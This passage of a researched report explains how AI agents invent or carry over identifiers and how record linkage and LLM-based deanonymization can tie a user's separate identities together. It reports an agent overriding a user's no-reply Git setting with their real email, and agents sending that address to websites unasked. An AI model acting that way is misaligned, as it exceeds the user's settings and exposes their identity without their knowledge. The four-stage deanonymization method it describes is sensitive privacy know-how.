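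Other models' passwords followed obvious patterns but seldom repeated in full. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v", but its 50 first suggestions included only one repeat, and Gemini 3 Flash's 50 included none. Two strangers may therefore be much less likely to get the same password from some models than from others.

Agents also invent passwords during real tasks. Irregular saw ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, make one up while registering an account on the forum Hacker News. Coding agents sometimes put invented passwords in database settings when the developer hadn't mentioned passwords. A password is not an identifier, but an agent could invent a random-looking username or project code in the same way.

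Agents that can run commands could avoid the problem by getting the string from a proper random generator. The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually did this when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but tended to make one up when asked to "suggest" one.

### Usernames, email addresses and callsigns

No study appears to have counted how often models repeat the usernames, email addresses or callsigns they invent. Agents probably build many usernames and addresses from a person's name, so these would repeat to some extent when the names do. If a username is already taken on a website, the agent has to change it, perhaps by adding a number, but the same username can still appear on different sites. For callsigns, the nearest evidence is that models often choose the word "serendipity", which suggests that letting them pick any word won't guarantee variety.

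Even for personal names, filling in a form field differs from answering a request for a fictional character. An agent preparing Joan's fan-fiction program for release would already have read her files, which could make the names it invents more varied. Smith found that adding random material to the request increased variety, and that a few ordinary English words worked best. The models produced 288 different names without added material and nearly 800 with the best kinds.

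Context can also narrow the choice of names. Sonnet 4.5 called all 100 of Voss's software developers Marcus Chen, but it never used that name in Brzozowski and Chung's 30 requests for a single fictional expert. Software developers had the least varied names of any role in Voss's test, and a model filling in the author field of a software project may well choose a name as it would for a software developer. The collision probability for real author fields could therefore be well above or well below the averages from fiction.

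## How strongly does a shared identifier suggest a shared owner?

A shared identifier is strong evidence of a shared owner only if one person's records agree on it far more often than different people's records do. A rare username that an agent keeps reusing for one user can be nearly conclusive evidence, but a name that a model gives to everyone provides almost none. Nobody appears to have measured these rates for fields that agents filled in, so the calculations for agents below use assumed numbers. The measurements from real records cover names that people chose and defaults that ordinary software supplied.

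### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The standard way to weigh such evidence comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The two statisticians worked at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics and wanted computers to decide which records in two large files belonged to the same person. Their method compares a pair of records field by field, and needs two probabilities for each field:

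- m is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to one person.
- u is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the record-linkage program Splink, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For surnames, m is below 1 because a person's surname may differ between two records after a typo or a marriage, and u is above 0 because strangers sometimes have the same surname.

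When two records agree on a field, the match weight is log₂(m/u), where m is the probability of agreement if the records belong to one person and u is the probability if they belong to two. If m is 0.9 and u is 0.01, agreement is 90 times as likely for one person as for two, and its weight is 6.5 bits. Disagreement has a weight of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is −3.3 bits in this example. If either record lacks the field, the weight is zero, so an empty author field is not evidence either way.

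Fellegi and Sunter also let the weight depend on which value the records share. If a fraction p of people have a certain name, both records of one person will show it with probability p (ignoring errors), and the records of two strangers will both show it with probability p × p. The ratio is 1/p and the weight is log₂(1/p), so a match is worth about 10 bits for a name that one person in 1,000 has, and about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million name. The examples below start from one record and its name, which is often easier. Then m is the chance that the owner's other record has the same name, and u is the chance that a stranger's record has it.

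The original method adds up the weights and compares the total with two cutoffs. Pairs above the upper cutoff are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person checks the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to check. The rule doesn't give the probability that a particular pair is a match, because that also depends on how likely a match was beforehand. Splink includes this as prior odds:

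log₂(odds of a match) = log₂(prior odds) + sum of the match weights

A total of 0 bits means a 50% chance of a match, 3 bits about 90%, and 7 bits about 99%.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer has one of Joan's records and is looking for another among a million candidates, exactly one of which is hers. The prior odds are about one to a million, or −19.9 bits. Assume m is 0.9 for every field.

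If a candidate has the same username, and only one stranger in 100 million would have it, m/u is 90 million. This gives odds of 90 to 1 that the record is Joan's.

A matching full name is much weaker evidence. If one person in 100,000 has the name, about ten strangers among the million candidates will share it, and the chance that a given match is Joan is only 8%. If the city also matches, and one stranger in 100 lives there, the chance rises to 89%, because an average of only 0.1 strangers will match on both name and city.

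| Fields that agree | u | Total weight of the agreements | Probability of a shared owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 1 in 100 million | 26.4 bits | 99% |
| Full name | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 bits | 8% |
| Full name and city | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 22.9 bits | 89% |

The number of candidates matters as much as the name. The colleague who thinks the owner is one of 1,000 developers starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 for each developer, so the same full name that gave an 8% probability of a shared owner among a million candidates gives 99% among these. Someone who already has some reason to suspect Joan needs much less evidence than a data broker searching the whole internet.

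An m of 0.9 is high for usernames. *Linky* (2019) cites earlier research which found that 59% of users prefer to reuse the same one. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) found that only 38% of people with both a Twitter and a Facebook account had the same or a similar username on both. But lowering m to 0.38 only reduces the odds for the username from 90:1 to 38:1, which is still a 97% probability. The strength of a link depends mostly on u, which can vary by a factor of millions.

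### When an agent wrote the name

Now suppose that agents filled in the author field in all million records, and that half of the records have the same name. For this name, u is 0.5. If m is still 0.9, agreement on the name provides only 0.8 bits of evidence. Half a million strangers have the name, and about 5,000 of them also live in Joan's city. The chance that a record matching on both name and city is hers is about 1 in 6,200.

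A linker that takes its name frequencies from human records, where one person in 100,000 has this name, will still report an 89% chance of a shared owner. The arithmetic is right, but u, the chance that a different owner would have this name, comes from the wrong population. The share of one half is only an assumption, but not an unreasonable one, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all 100 software developers in Voss's test the same name.

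Fellegi and Sunter's formulas for names assume that mistakes are so rare that two records almost never contain the same wrong name. That is reasonable for typing errors, which differ from one clerk to the next, but a model can enter the same invented name for thousands of users. Fellegi and Sunter also say that weights from one linkage remain valid for another only if the "record generating processes are unaltered". The process changes when agents start filling in author fields that people used to fill in or leave blank.

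A careful linker could avoid the error by counting how often each name appears in the files being linked, which Fellegi and Sunter allow for. A name in half the records would stand out. But a colleague who finds two projects through a search engine doesn't have that count and can only judge how unusual the name sounds. Even a linker with a count would ideally separate the records filled in by agents from the others, but an ordinary author field doesn't show which are which.

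### Fresh invention and reuse

That example kept m at 0.9 for simplicity. When an agent writes the name, m depends on whether the agent can reuse that name for the same user.

If the model invents a name afresh each time, and nothing about the user affects its choice, it is just as likely to pick a given name for Joan's second project as for a stranger's project. Then m/u is 1 and the weight of an agreement is zero, however rare the name is. The agreement shows only that the same model, or one with similar habits, probably wrote both names.

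A shared model can be slight evidence of a shared owner if people tend to stick to one model. Suppose that only one model invents a certain name, that this model filled in a fraction s of the candidate records, and that Joan uses only that model. Her second record then always comes from that model, while a stranger's does with probability s. The ratio m/u is therefore 1/s, however often the model invents the name. The agreement provides 1 bit of evidence if the model filled in half the records and 6.6 bits if it filled in 1% of them, still far short of the 20 bits needed to make a match as likely as not among a million candidates.

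Reusing a name is very different from inventing one. Let r be the chance that the agent carries over the name from Joan's earlier project, and let p be the chance that the model picks that name when it invents one. Then u = p and m = r + (1 − r)p. The table gives some assumed cases, again with a million candidates.

| What the agent does | p | r | Weight of the agreement | Probability of a shared owner |
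|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always invents afresh, common name | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.0001% |
| Always invents afresh, rare name | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 bits | 0.0001% |
| Usually reuses, common name | 1 in 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 bits | 0.0002% |
| Usually reuses, rare name | 1 in 100 million | 0.9 | 26.4 bits | 99% |
| Seldom reuses, rare name | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 19.9 bits | 50% |

A real observer doesn't know whether Joan's agent has a memory, so the last row is probably closest to their position. An agent would almost never invent such a rare name twice independently, so when the name appears twice, reuse is by far the likelier explanation. Even if agents reuse only one name in 100, the match raises the probability that the records share an owner from one in a million to one in two.

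If a model's names are more varied, strangers are less likely to receive the same one, so there are fewer false links. But if an agent reuses a name, its rarity also makes it stronger evidence of a shared owner.

An agent without a memory might still reuse a name more often for the same user than across different users, though nobody appears to have tested this. Joan's projects may contain similar files, and she may phrase her requests the same way each time. If that makes the model more likely to choose the same name, m is higher than u.

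A derived identifier needs no such analysis. Splink describes a perfect identifier as one that always agrees between records of the same person (m = 1) and never agrees between records of different people (u = 0), and a personal email address comes close.

### When fields are not independent

Adding weights assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the records share an owner. Among strangers, for instance, a chance match on name must not make a match on address more likely. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives two exceptions: a postcode almost determines the city, and a first name usually reveals gender. A linker that adds the weights of both fields in such a pair counts much of the same evidence twice.

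Perito and colleagues compared 2.6 million Google usernames with the names on the same profiles. They found that 70% of the usernames contained the owner's first or last name, and about 30% contained both names and no digits.

Names and usernames could be even more closely connected when agents invent them. Suppose two records share the author name Corin Vasey and the username "cvasey_dev", with the frequencies from the worked example. A linker that treats the fields as independent adds 16.5 and 26.4 bits and reports odds of 8 million to 1 that the records share an owner. But if agents always build the username from the name in this way, any two records with the same name also have the same username, so the matching username adds no evidence. The probability of a shared owner is then 8%, the same as for the name alone.

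The practical effect of dependence between fields varies with the data. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would still work despite some dependence if the files contained enough identifying information, although the weights would no longer correspond to real probabilities. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) points out, however, that a single cause often makes several fields of a true match disagree, and that the estimates of m, u and the weights then lose their meaning.

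*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes a comparison that partly reconciles these views. A model that allowed for dependence was about as accurate as the Fellegi-Sunter model when the fields distinguished people well, and more accurate when they distinguished people poorly. If agents gave many users the same name, the name field would become worse at distinguishing people, and allowing for dependence could then improve accuracy.

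### How identifying are human usernames?

The u of one in 100 million was an assumption, but Perito and colleagues estimated the frequencies of real usernames. They collected 3.5 million usernames from public Google profiles and 6.5 million from eBay. They also used three smaller lists, from their own research center, MySpace and Finnish forums.

The researchers trained a Markov chain, a statistical model that here predicts each character from the few before it. They didn't just count each username because any username missing from the lists would then get a probability of zero. After "sara", for example, the next character is likely to be "h". Multiplying the probabilities of all the characters gives the probability P of the whole username. Its surprisal, in bits, is log₂(1/P).

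This is the same quantity as Fellegi and Sunter's weight for an agreement on a particular value. Perito and colleagues then estimate the probability that two accounts with the same username belong to one person, in a population of W people, as

1 ÷ ((W − 1)P + 1)

The Fellegi-Sunter model gives exactly this answer if the prior odds are 1 to W − 1 and people always reuse their usernames (m = 1).

The rarer a shared username is, the more strongly it suggests a shared owner. "johnsmith" has a surprisal (a measure of rarity) of 21.9 bits. About 500 other people would choose it among the 1.93 billion internet users that Perito and colleagues assumed, so two accounts with that name have a 0.2% probability of sharing an owner. For "c.castelluccia", a variant of one researcher's name with a surprisal of 45.6 bits, the probability is over 99.99%.

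The average surprisal was above 35 bits for both Google and eBay usernames, and at least three-quarters of the usernames in every list had 30 bits or more. At exactly 30 bits, the formula used by Perito and colleagues gives only about a 50% chance of singling out a user among a billion people, because roughly one other person would have the same username. Reaching 99.9% takes 40 bits, so their conclusion that a username alone can single out most of these users is a little too strong. MIT Technology Review's *How Your Username May Betray You* (2011) reports that only about half of the usernames on one site could be linked to a profile elsewhere.

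The second part of the study covered people who vary their usernames. The Google users had 2.3 different usernames on average, and some had listed their other accounts on their profiles, so the researchers could tell which usernames belonged together. They took 10,000 pairs of usernames with the same owner and 10,000 random pairs, and shuffled them all. A program then looked for the most similar partner for each username and linked the two if their similarity was above a cutoff.

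The best method combined the Markov chain with the probability of each edit, such as adding a digit or deleting a letter. It linked "daniele.perito" with "d.perito", which differ by six letters, but not "johnsmith" with "john.smith", which differ only by a dot, because so many people could have chosen either. This method had the highest precision (the share of its links that were correct) up to a recall (the share of true pairs it found) of 71%. Perito and colleagues call the precision high but show it only in a graph.

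This test was much easier than a search of the internet, since each username had only about 40,000 possible partners. The program's cutoff also shows how much the number of candidates matters. The program linked "daniele.perito" with "d.perito" on a score of 0.006, which is less than 1% if read as the probability the formula is meant to produce. That score passed because the researchers had set the cutoff at 0.00056, the value that gave the best accuracy on their training data.

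This method would overestimate the rarity of usernames that a model keeps inventing. The Markov chain was trained on usernames people chose, so it could rate "cvasey_dev" as very rare even if agents had registered it on thousands of sites. A milder version of this problem appeared in the research center's list. Its usernames had the highest surprisal of all, apparently because the center forms them by joining people's first and last names, but anyone who knew that rule and the person's name could have predicted them.

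### Matching people across whole networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the Perito study directly. In the closest later test, Goga and colleagues matched Twitter profiles to Facebook profiles using usernames, real names, locations, photos and friends. They found that 20% of Twitter and Facebook profiles with the same username belonged to different people.

Researchers first followed the usual practice and tested their programs on a random sample of 850 people with profiles on both Twitter and Facebook. The best programs found over 90% of the true matches at 95% precision. But hardly anyone in a random sample shares a name, so for the second test, the researchers searched all of Facebook for people with names or usernames similar to each Twitter user's. This gave an average of 320 candidates per person. The best program found only 15% of the true matches at 95% precision, or 19% after extra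 training on similar-looking profiles.

A program that treated the fields as independent did far worse. It was among the best on the random sample, but only 4.5% of its links were correct on the harder test. Goga and colleagues explain that it relied almost entirely on names, which separated people well in the random sample but not in the harder test. Human workers who chose from the ten most similar Facebook profiles identified 40% of the Twitter users and got another 4% wrong.

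The study also suggests that the 71% recall in the Perito study is higher than it would be for ordinary users. Goga and colleagues used two groups of people whose accounts they could already connect. The first came from a list of email addresses that spammers had used, which probably covers a fairly ordinary mix of users. The second had listed their own accounts on Google+. At 95% precision, the best program found 19% of the matches in the first group and 50% in the second. Perito and colleagues relied on people like the second group, who don't mind being found and may take care to keep their profiles consistent.

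Both studies are over ten years old, and neither program could read what people had posted. But the drop from 90% to 19% came mostly from adding strangers with similar names, and there would be more such strangers if AI agents kept inventing the same names.

### Default names in software projects

Software has for years supplied shared author names in one large set of records, Git commits (saved changes). According to *ALFAA* (2019), some Git programs fill in a default author, such as the computer's name, which then stays with every commit. The most frequent author names in its data included "nobody", "root" and "Administrator", each shared by many people.

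Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, tried to work out which of 107 million author entries, from 5.9 billion commits, belonged to the same people. The placeholder entry "Your Name <you@example.com>" accounted for 9.1 million commits, so an analyst who mistook it for a person would rank it among the most productive developers in the world.

Such values do the most damage when a linker chains its matches. If record A matches B on a name, and B matches C on an email address, the linker groups all three together. An earlier map of the same collection had merged 3,006,318 author entries into one supposed person this way. Measured against pairs that people had checked, its precision was 52% with that cluster and 95% without it. Mockus's new map has a precision of 88%, and its largest cluster contains 6,910 entries. The tradeoff is that it finds only 70% of the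 true matches.

The companion paper, *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026), describes how hard it was to break up these clusters. Obvious placeholders were part of the problem, but the worst values were "rare enough to look identifying" but meaningless, such as an email address that a relay service had put in many people's records. A trained classifier gave links through such addresses high scores, because an exact match on an unusual address is normally excellent evidence. Mockus then blanked out more than 100,000 suspicious email addresses, usernames and names, but this shrank the largest cluster by only 6%. Mockus finally succeeded by finding the 2,000 entries that held the cluster together and stopping them from connecting others. About 98% of those entries had no email address on the suspicious list.

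Links were more often false when an entry matched many others. Mockus could check 2.6 million links against GitHub account numbers. When both entries in a link had fewer than ten matches, 5.7% of the links were false. When the entry with more matches had between 100 and 499, 99.8% were false.

Invented names could be harder to catch than these defaults. A linker can put "Your Name" on a list of values to ignore because it is plainly a placeholder. But "Marcus Chen" looks like a real person's name, and some records that contain it do belong to people called Marcus Chen, so a linker that ignored it everywhere would also lose true matches.

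## How can a filled field connect identities that a user keeps apart?

A filled field connects two identities when an agent writes a value that belongs to one into a record of the other. A real email address links identities more reliably than an invented name, because it already belongs to one person. The best-documented cases come from software development, where agents and the products built around them have put users' email addresses into saved code changes and web requests. There is less evidence about names that an agent remembers from one project and reuses in another, and that evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of personal information.

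### How Git chooses an author

Every Git commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who saved it. Each has a name and an email address. Git normally copies these details from the settings on the user's computer, as kody-w explains in *The Attribution Problem*. Users don't type them in for each commit, so Joan could publish a project without ever seeing these fields.

Git can get the address from several places, which the table lists from highest priority to lowest. The table is based largely on *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a guide from Aident AI, which sells tools for agents.

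| Source of the address | Where it applies | How it could expose Joan |
|---|---|---|
| An option typed with the command, or an environment variable | That command or terminal session | The agent types in her account email |
| The project's own settings | One project | Someone copied the settings from her invoice program |
| The computer's general settings | Every project without its own | Her work email goes into the fan-fiction program |
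| Git's guess | When there is no setting | Her login name becomes part of an address |

*Where Did Git Find My Email Address?* (Golubić, 2026) describes a commit from a newly set up computer that had the address kgolubic@example.com, which Golubić had never typed. Git had guessed it by joining the Windows login name to the computer's name. No inbox existed at that address, but a login name such as "jpetrie" on a work laptop would be enough for a colleague to recognize the user. Git prints a warning when it guesses, but an agent might read the warning and not pass it on to the user. Git shows the "Please tell me who you are" error only if it can't build a usable address.

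An agent that runs commands on Joan's computer uses whatever settings are there, so her name can get into a public record without the model choosing anything. Something similar happened to kody-w, whose copy of Claude Code wrote 338 lines of code for another developer's project and submitted them under kody-w's GitHub account. The project accepted them in January 2026, and kody-w found out weeks later, when someone mentioned it.

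The submission's description included the words "Generated with Claude Code". But kody-w was in both the author field and the project's list of contributors, so disclosing that an AI wrote the code didn't hide whose account it came from.

### From an email address to a profile

A commit on Joan's computer is visible only to people who can use that computer. She publishes it by pushing it, which means uploading it to a shared copy of the project. GitHub's *Private emails, now more private* (2017) warns that a push to a public project also publishes the author data.

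GitHub then compares the commit's email address with the addresses its users have registered. If one matches, GitHub credits the commit to that account and links to its profile. If a commit to the fan-fiction program contains Joan's work address, her legal name and photograph could appear beside saltmarsh's code. GitHub would already have found the account, so an observer wouldn't need to search for a matching record or judge how rare the address is.

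The profile link can also appear later. GitHub's *setting your email in git* advises people whose commits aren't linking to their account to check that the commit address matches the account address. It says new commits should then link at once, while old ones may take some time. So a commit whose address matches no account today could link to Joan's profile if she registers that address next year.

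The address stays in the commit even if it matches no account. Aident AI gives users a command that lists every author address in a project's history, so they can check for mistakes. Anyone who has downloaded a public project can run the same command. Researchers already compare such entries on a very large scale, as Mockus did for the map of authors.

### Why corrections require rewriting history

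Golubić points out that changing Git's settings doesn't change existing commits. Git calculates each commit's ID from its contents, which include the author's name and email address and the ID of the previous commit. So if Joan corrects the author of an old commit, that commit's ID changes, and so does the ID of every commit after it.

Suppose Joan finds her work address in the third of 50 commits. She has to replace that commit and the 47 after it, even if their own author fields are correct. If only the latest commit has the mistake and she hasn't pushed it, she can replace that commit with one command.

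After a push, other people may have copies of the old commits. Aident AI warns that rewriting published history disrupts everyone working from those copies, may require GitHub to clear stored pages, and might still miss some public copies. So Joan can easily fix a mistaken address before she publishes the project, but afterwards she may never be able to remove it completely.

### Claude Code and the account email

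Claude Code began exposing users' real email addresses after Anthropic tried to stop it from inventing names. *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports an explanation by Lydia Hallie, who works on Claude Code. Users had complained that Claude made up names for fields such as "@author" in code comments. Anthropic responded by putting the user's account email address into the model's context, the text it reads before replying. The model then copied that address into fields unrelated to code comments.

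Aident AI describes a bug report from July 25, 2026, about Claude Code version 2.1.220. The user who filed it said that Claude Code had used their real email address in ten commits on their computer. They had found the address in Claude Code's context, under the heading "userEmail". They had set Git to use a no-reply address, which GitHub supplies so that people can get credit for commits without publishing their real address. Claude Code overrode that setting by including the real address as an option in the command.

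When Aident AI wrote its guide, the report was still open, and Anthropic hadn't explained why the address was there. Hallie later confirmed that the address was in the context, but the only evidence for the ten commits is one user's report. The problem also existed before July. According to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code*, another user pointed out the "userEmail" text on April 25 and asked for a way to turn it off. That report was closed and labeled inactive.

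From September, users also reported that Claude Code was sending the address to websites. A web request normally includes a User-Agent line, which identifies the program making it. Some sites ask automated programs to add a contact address there, and Claude sometimes used the one in its context. Cornelißen explains that this happened in commands the model wrote itself. Claude Code's built-in web tools have a fixed User-Agent and weren't affected.

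Lazzaroni lists several of these reports:

- On September 18, a developer reported that Claude Code had sent their address to crates.io, a site for software written in the language Rust.
- On October 24, a user reported nine requests containing their address, which three helper agents had sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.
- On October 29, another user reported 15 such requests from four projects. In one case the agent sent the address six times during a single operation without telling the user.

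The users took these counts from their own session histories, which can't show how many other people were affected. Another user blamed the disclosures for dozens of scam emails a day, but Lazzaroni notes that nobody has established a connection.

A User-Agent line is less public than a commit, since normally only the site's operator sees it. But if two of the four projects contacted the same site, its operator could tell from the shared address that they probably had the same owner.

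Instructing the model didn't solve the problem. Cornelißen reports that from August, Claude's context included a rule to use the address only to identify the user and not to send it to outside services unasked. The request to crates.io came later. Cornelißen explains that a model weighs such a rule against other signals, such as a website's request for a contact.

In early November, Anthropic added a check that prompted the user before a web request or typed command sent the account email over the network. Hallie acknowledged that the check missed some cases, such as when Claude wrote a script and then ran it. On November 9, Anthropic narrowed the check. It now refuses a typed command only if the command contains the address and mentions a User-Agent, so that other commands no longer wait for the user.

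That check probably wouldn't prevent the commits in the July report. A command that sets the author's address wouldn't normally include a User-Agent. The later push publishes the address, but the address is stored in the commits, not in the push command.

Anthropic also planned to remove the address from the context in a release due the week of November 9. The additions and changes listed in its release notes up to November 10 don't include this. Removing the address should prevent many of these disclosures, but Claude might then go back to inventing authors, which was the original complaint.

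### When the product chooses the address

In Claude Code, the model chose where to put the address. A similar mistake in Cursor, a code editor whose agents can work on remote servers, came from the product itself.

In *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook*, Hexcles describes signing up for Cursor with a work address and connecting a GitHub account that had both a work address and a personal one, with the personal address set as primary. When an agent prepared changes for the employer's project, Cursor put the personal address in the "Co-authored-by" line, which credits an additional author.

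A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that the product always uses the GitHub account's primary address. The only workaround it gave was to change the primary address. A more careful model wouldn't have helped, and neither would telling the agent to use the work address, because the model didn't choose the value.

Cursor's rule resembles GitHub's own. According to GitHub's *Setting your commit email address*, GitHub associates a user's primary address with Git operations they carry out on its website. That is a sensible default for someone with one identity, but when someone uses the same GitHub account at work and at home, the right address depends on the project, and an account-wide setting can't vary by project.

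The forum post *Background Agents* describes a more direct link. A user with two GitHub accounts had signed up for Cursor with the first. They had set up Git for the second account and given Cursor access to it. But when an agent prepared a change in one of the second account's projects, the commits named "cursoragent" and the first account as authors. The user complained that this linked the two accounts. They were using a version from October 2025, and Cursor may have changed the behavior since.

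An observer usually has to find two records and notice that they share something. Here, one record was enough, because a project belonging to the second account named the first. Joan would have the same problem if she signed up for an agent under her legal name and then used that agent for saltmarsh's program. Even if she set every author field in the project correctly, the account in her legal name could still be listed as a co-author.

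### How a name travels between projects

People linked their own identities by reusing names long before AI agents existed. Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an online drug market, under a pseudonym. According to the criminal complaint against him (2013), someone using the name "altoid" mentioned the new market on two internet forums in January 2011. That October, "altoid" advertised for a technical expert on one of those forums and gave a contact address containing Ulbricht's full name. The reused username therefore linked the early posts about Silk Road to his real name.

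An agent with a memory could make the same mistake for Joan:

1. She asks it to open an account on a fan-fiction forum but doesn't give a username. It makes up "cvasey_dev".
2. It saves a note that this is Joan's username.
3. Months later, while preparing her invoice program for release, it needs a username for a software site and finds the note.
4. It registers "cvasey_dev" again, and the site displays the username beside her legal name.

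A colleague who searches for the username will now find both accounts. As with "altoid", the link depends on the name being rare and the two records being public. Unlike Ulbricht, who knew that he had used the name before, Joan may not know that she has a username.

The agent has no obvious reason to think it is doing anything wrong. Most people would be glad not to choose a new username for every site, and the note doesn't record that this one was only for fan fiction. A callsign could spread in the same way if an agent remembered signing one project's log as "Nightjar" and reused the name in the next project's.

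A name could also pass from one session to another without a saved note. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's desktop app can send messages to the user's other sessions, and those messages could include a username. On November 9, Anthropic raised the number of messages a session can send before it waits for the user to type again from 10 to 20. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code stores past sessions as files on the user's computer. An agent that can open those files could find a username from another project. None of the reports above describes either happening.

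The closest experiments test whether models reveal other kinds of personal information in the wrong setting. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models memories of fictional users, each with more than 100 personal details, and had the models do various tasks for those users. A detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, just as the username saltmarsh belongs on a fan-fiction site but not in an invoice program.

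The worst model revealed up to 69% of details inappropriately. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% on a single task, but its total rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The same prompt could expose different details on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

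*AgentDAM*, by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues (2025), tested agents that act on websites. The agents received private information with their tasks and sometimes used details that the tasks didn't require. Because the information came with the current task, this is closer to deriving an identifier than to carrying one over.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how often an agent reuses a username. Usernames could be harder to protect than the details in these tests, because a model may recognize a medical diagnosis as private wherever it appears, but "cvasey_dev" looks harmless unless the model has information about where else Joan's agent has used it.

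The rise over 40 tasks matters because one mistake is enough to link Joan's identities. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly carrying the username into each project, independently of the others. The chance that this happens at least once in 40 projects is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

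## What can language models add to the search for a hidden identity?

Language models can find the person behind a pseudonym even when no name, username or email address connects the two. They pick out small facts in ordinary writing, such as a job, a city or a hobby, and look for someone who fits them all. In published tests, they found far more people this way than an older matching method did, often for a few dollars each. But none of these tests appears to have measured how a value that an agent filled in would affect the search, so that effect has to be inferred.

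### The Netflix study

The idea of identifying people by combining harmless facts is older than language models. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million dated movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

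Their program compared the known facts with every record and gave each record a score. Rarely rated movies counted for more, because each movie's weight was 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who had rated it. A movie with 100 ratings counted 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program picked the highest-scoring record only if it beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reported no match.

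Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, the program still singled out 84% of subscribers from eight movies outside the 500 most popular, even if two were wrong.

A few facts were enough to identify someone because each additional title ruled out most of the remaining candidates. Almost every movie had ratings from hundreds of subscribers, so one title seldom identified anyone. But for most subscribers, nobody else in the data had rated even roughly the same set of movies.

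In these tests, the known facts came from the Netflix records, with errors added. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. They matched two of them to Netflix records that scored 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up. They couldn't confirm the matches, but leads that large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

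They also pointed out that such a link is hard to escape. A subscriber who starts again under a new pseudonym can't discuss the same movies without risking the same match. If a colleague connects saltmarsh to Joan, a new pseudonym will protect her only if she also stops mentioning whatever gave her away.

### Naming people from their writing

The Netflix method needs a table of movies, ratings and dates, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary sentences. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to read those sentences. In their first experiments, a model summarized what a person had written, and an agent with web search then tried to name the person. This cost $1 to $4 per person.

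The most realistic experiment used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, which is 27% of the scientists it tried to identify and about 7% of all the participants. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

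Nobody has a list of the interviewees' true identities, so these figures depend on the researchers' own checks. Lermen also cautions about this in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the work.

For more reliable answers, the researchers used 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had made their identities public by linking to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the information it had about each user, and the agent then tried to identify them. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest.

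Two smaller tests used Reddit. The agent named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five incorrectly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it got nine right and one wrong. Many of the career posts were about software engineering in general and didn't mention an employer or project, which probably explains the lower success rate. Joan's fan-fiction program might be similarly hard to trace if its description covers only what the program does.

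### The four-stage method

An agent's web searches are hard to study because researchers can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method that searches a fixed set of candidates, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model turns each person's posts into a short summary of revealing facts, such as "pediatric nurse" or "keeps ball pythons".
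2. **Search.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model reads the 15 or 100 closest candidates and chooses the best match.
4. **Calibrate.** A model states its confidence in each match, or compares matches two at a time to rank them. The researchers keep only the matches above a cutoff.

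A higher cutoff means fewer wrong matches (higher precision) but also fewer true ones (lower recall).

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. In the first, it had to find the Hacker News account of each person behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. In the second, it had to match people's posts in Reddit's main movie forum with their posts in smaller movie forums, using only their opinions of movies. In the third, it had to match earlier and later parts of Reddit users' histories, separated by at least a year.

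The baseline in each case was a version of the Netflix method adapted to the data.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Baseline recall at 99% precision | Language-model recall at 99% precision | Language-model recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Between movie forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier to later Reddit posts | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

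Even with precision lowered to 90%, the baseline found only 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts and 0.4% of the later Reddit histories. The Reason stage greatly increased recall; without it, recall on Hacker News at 99% precision was 4.4%.

The 45.1% may be a little high, since another analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates and precision.

The movie test shows that people are easier to identify when they reveal more small facts. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one movie in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

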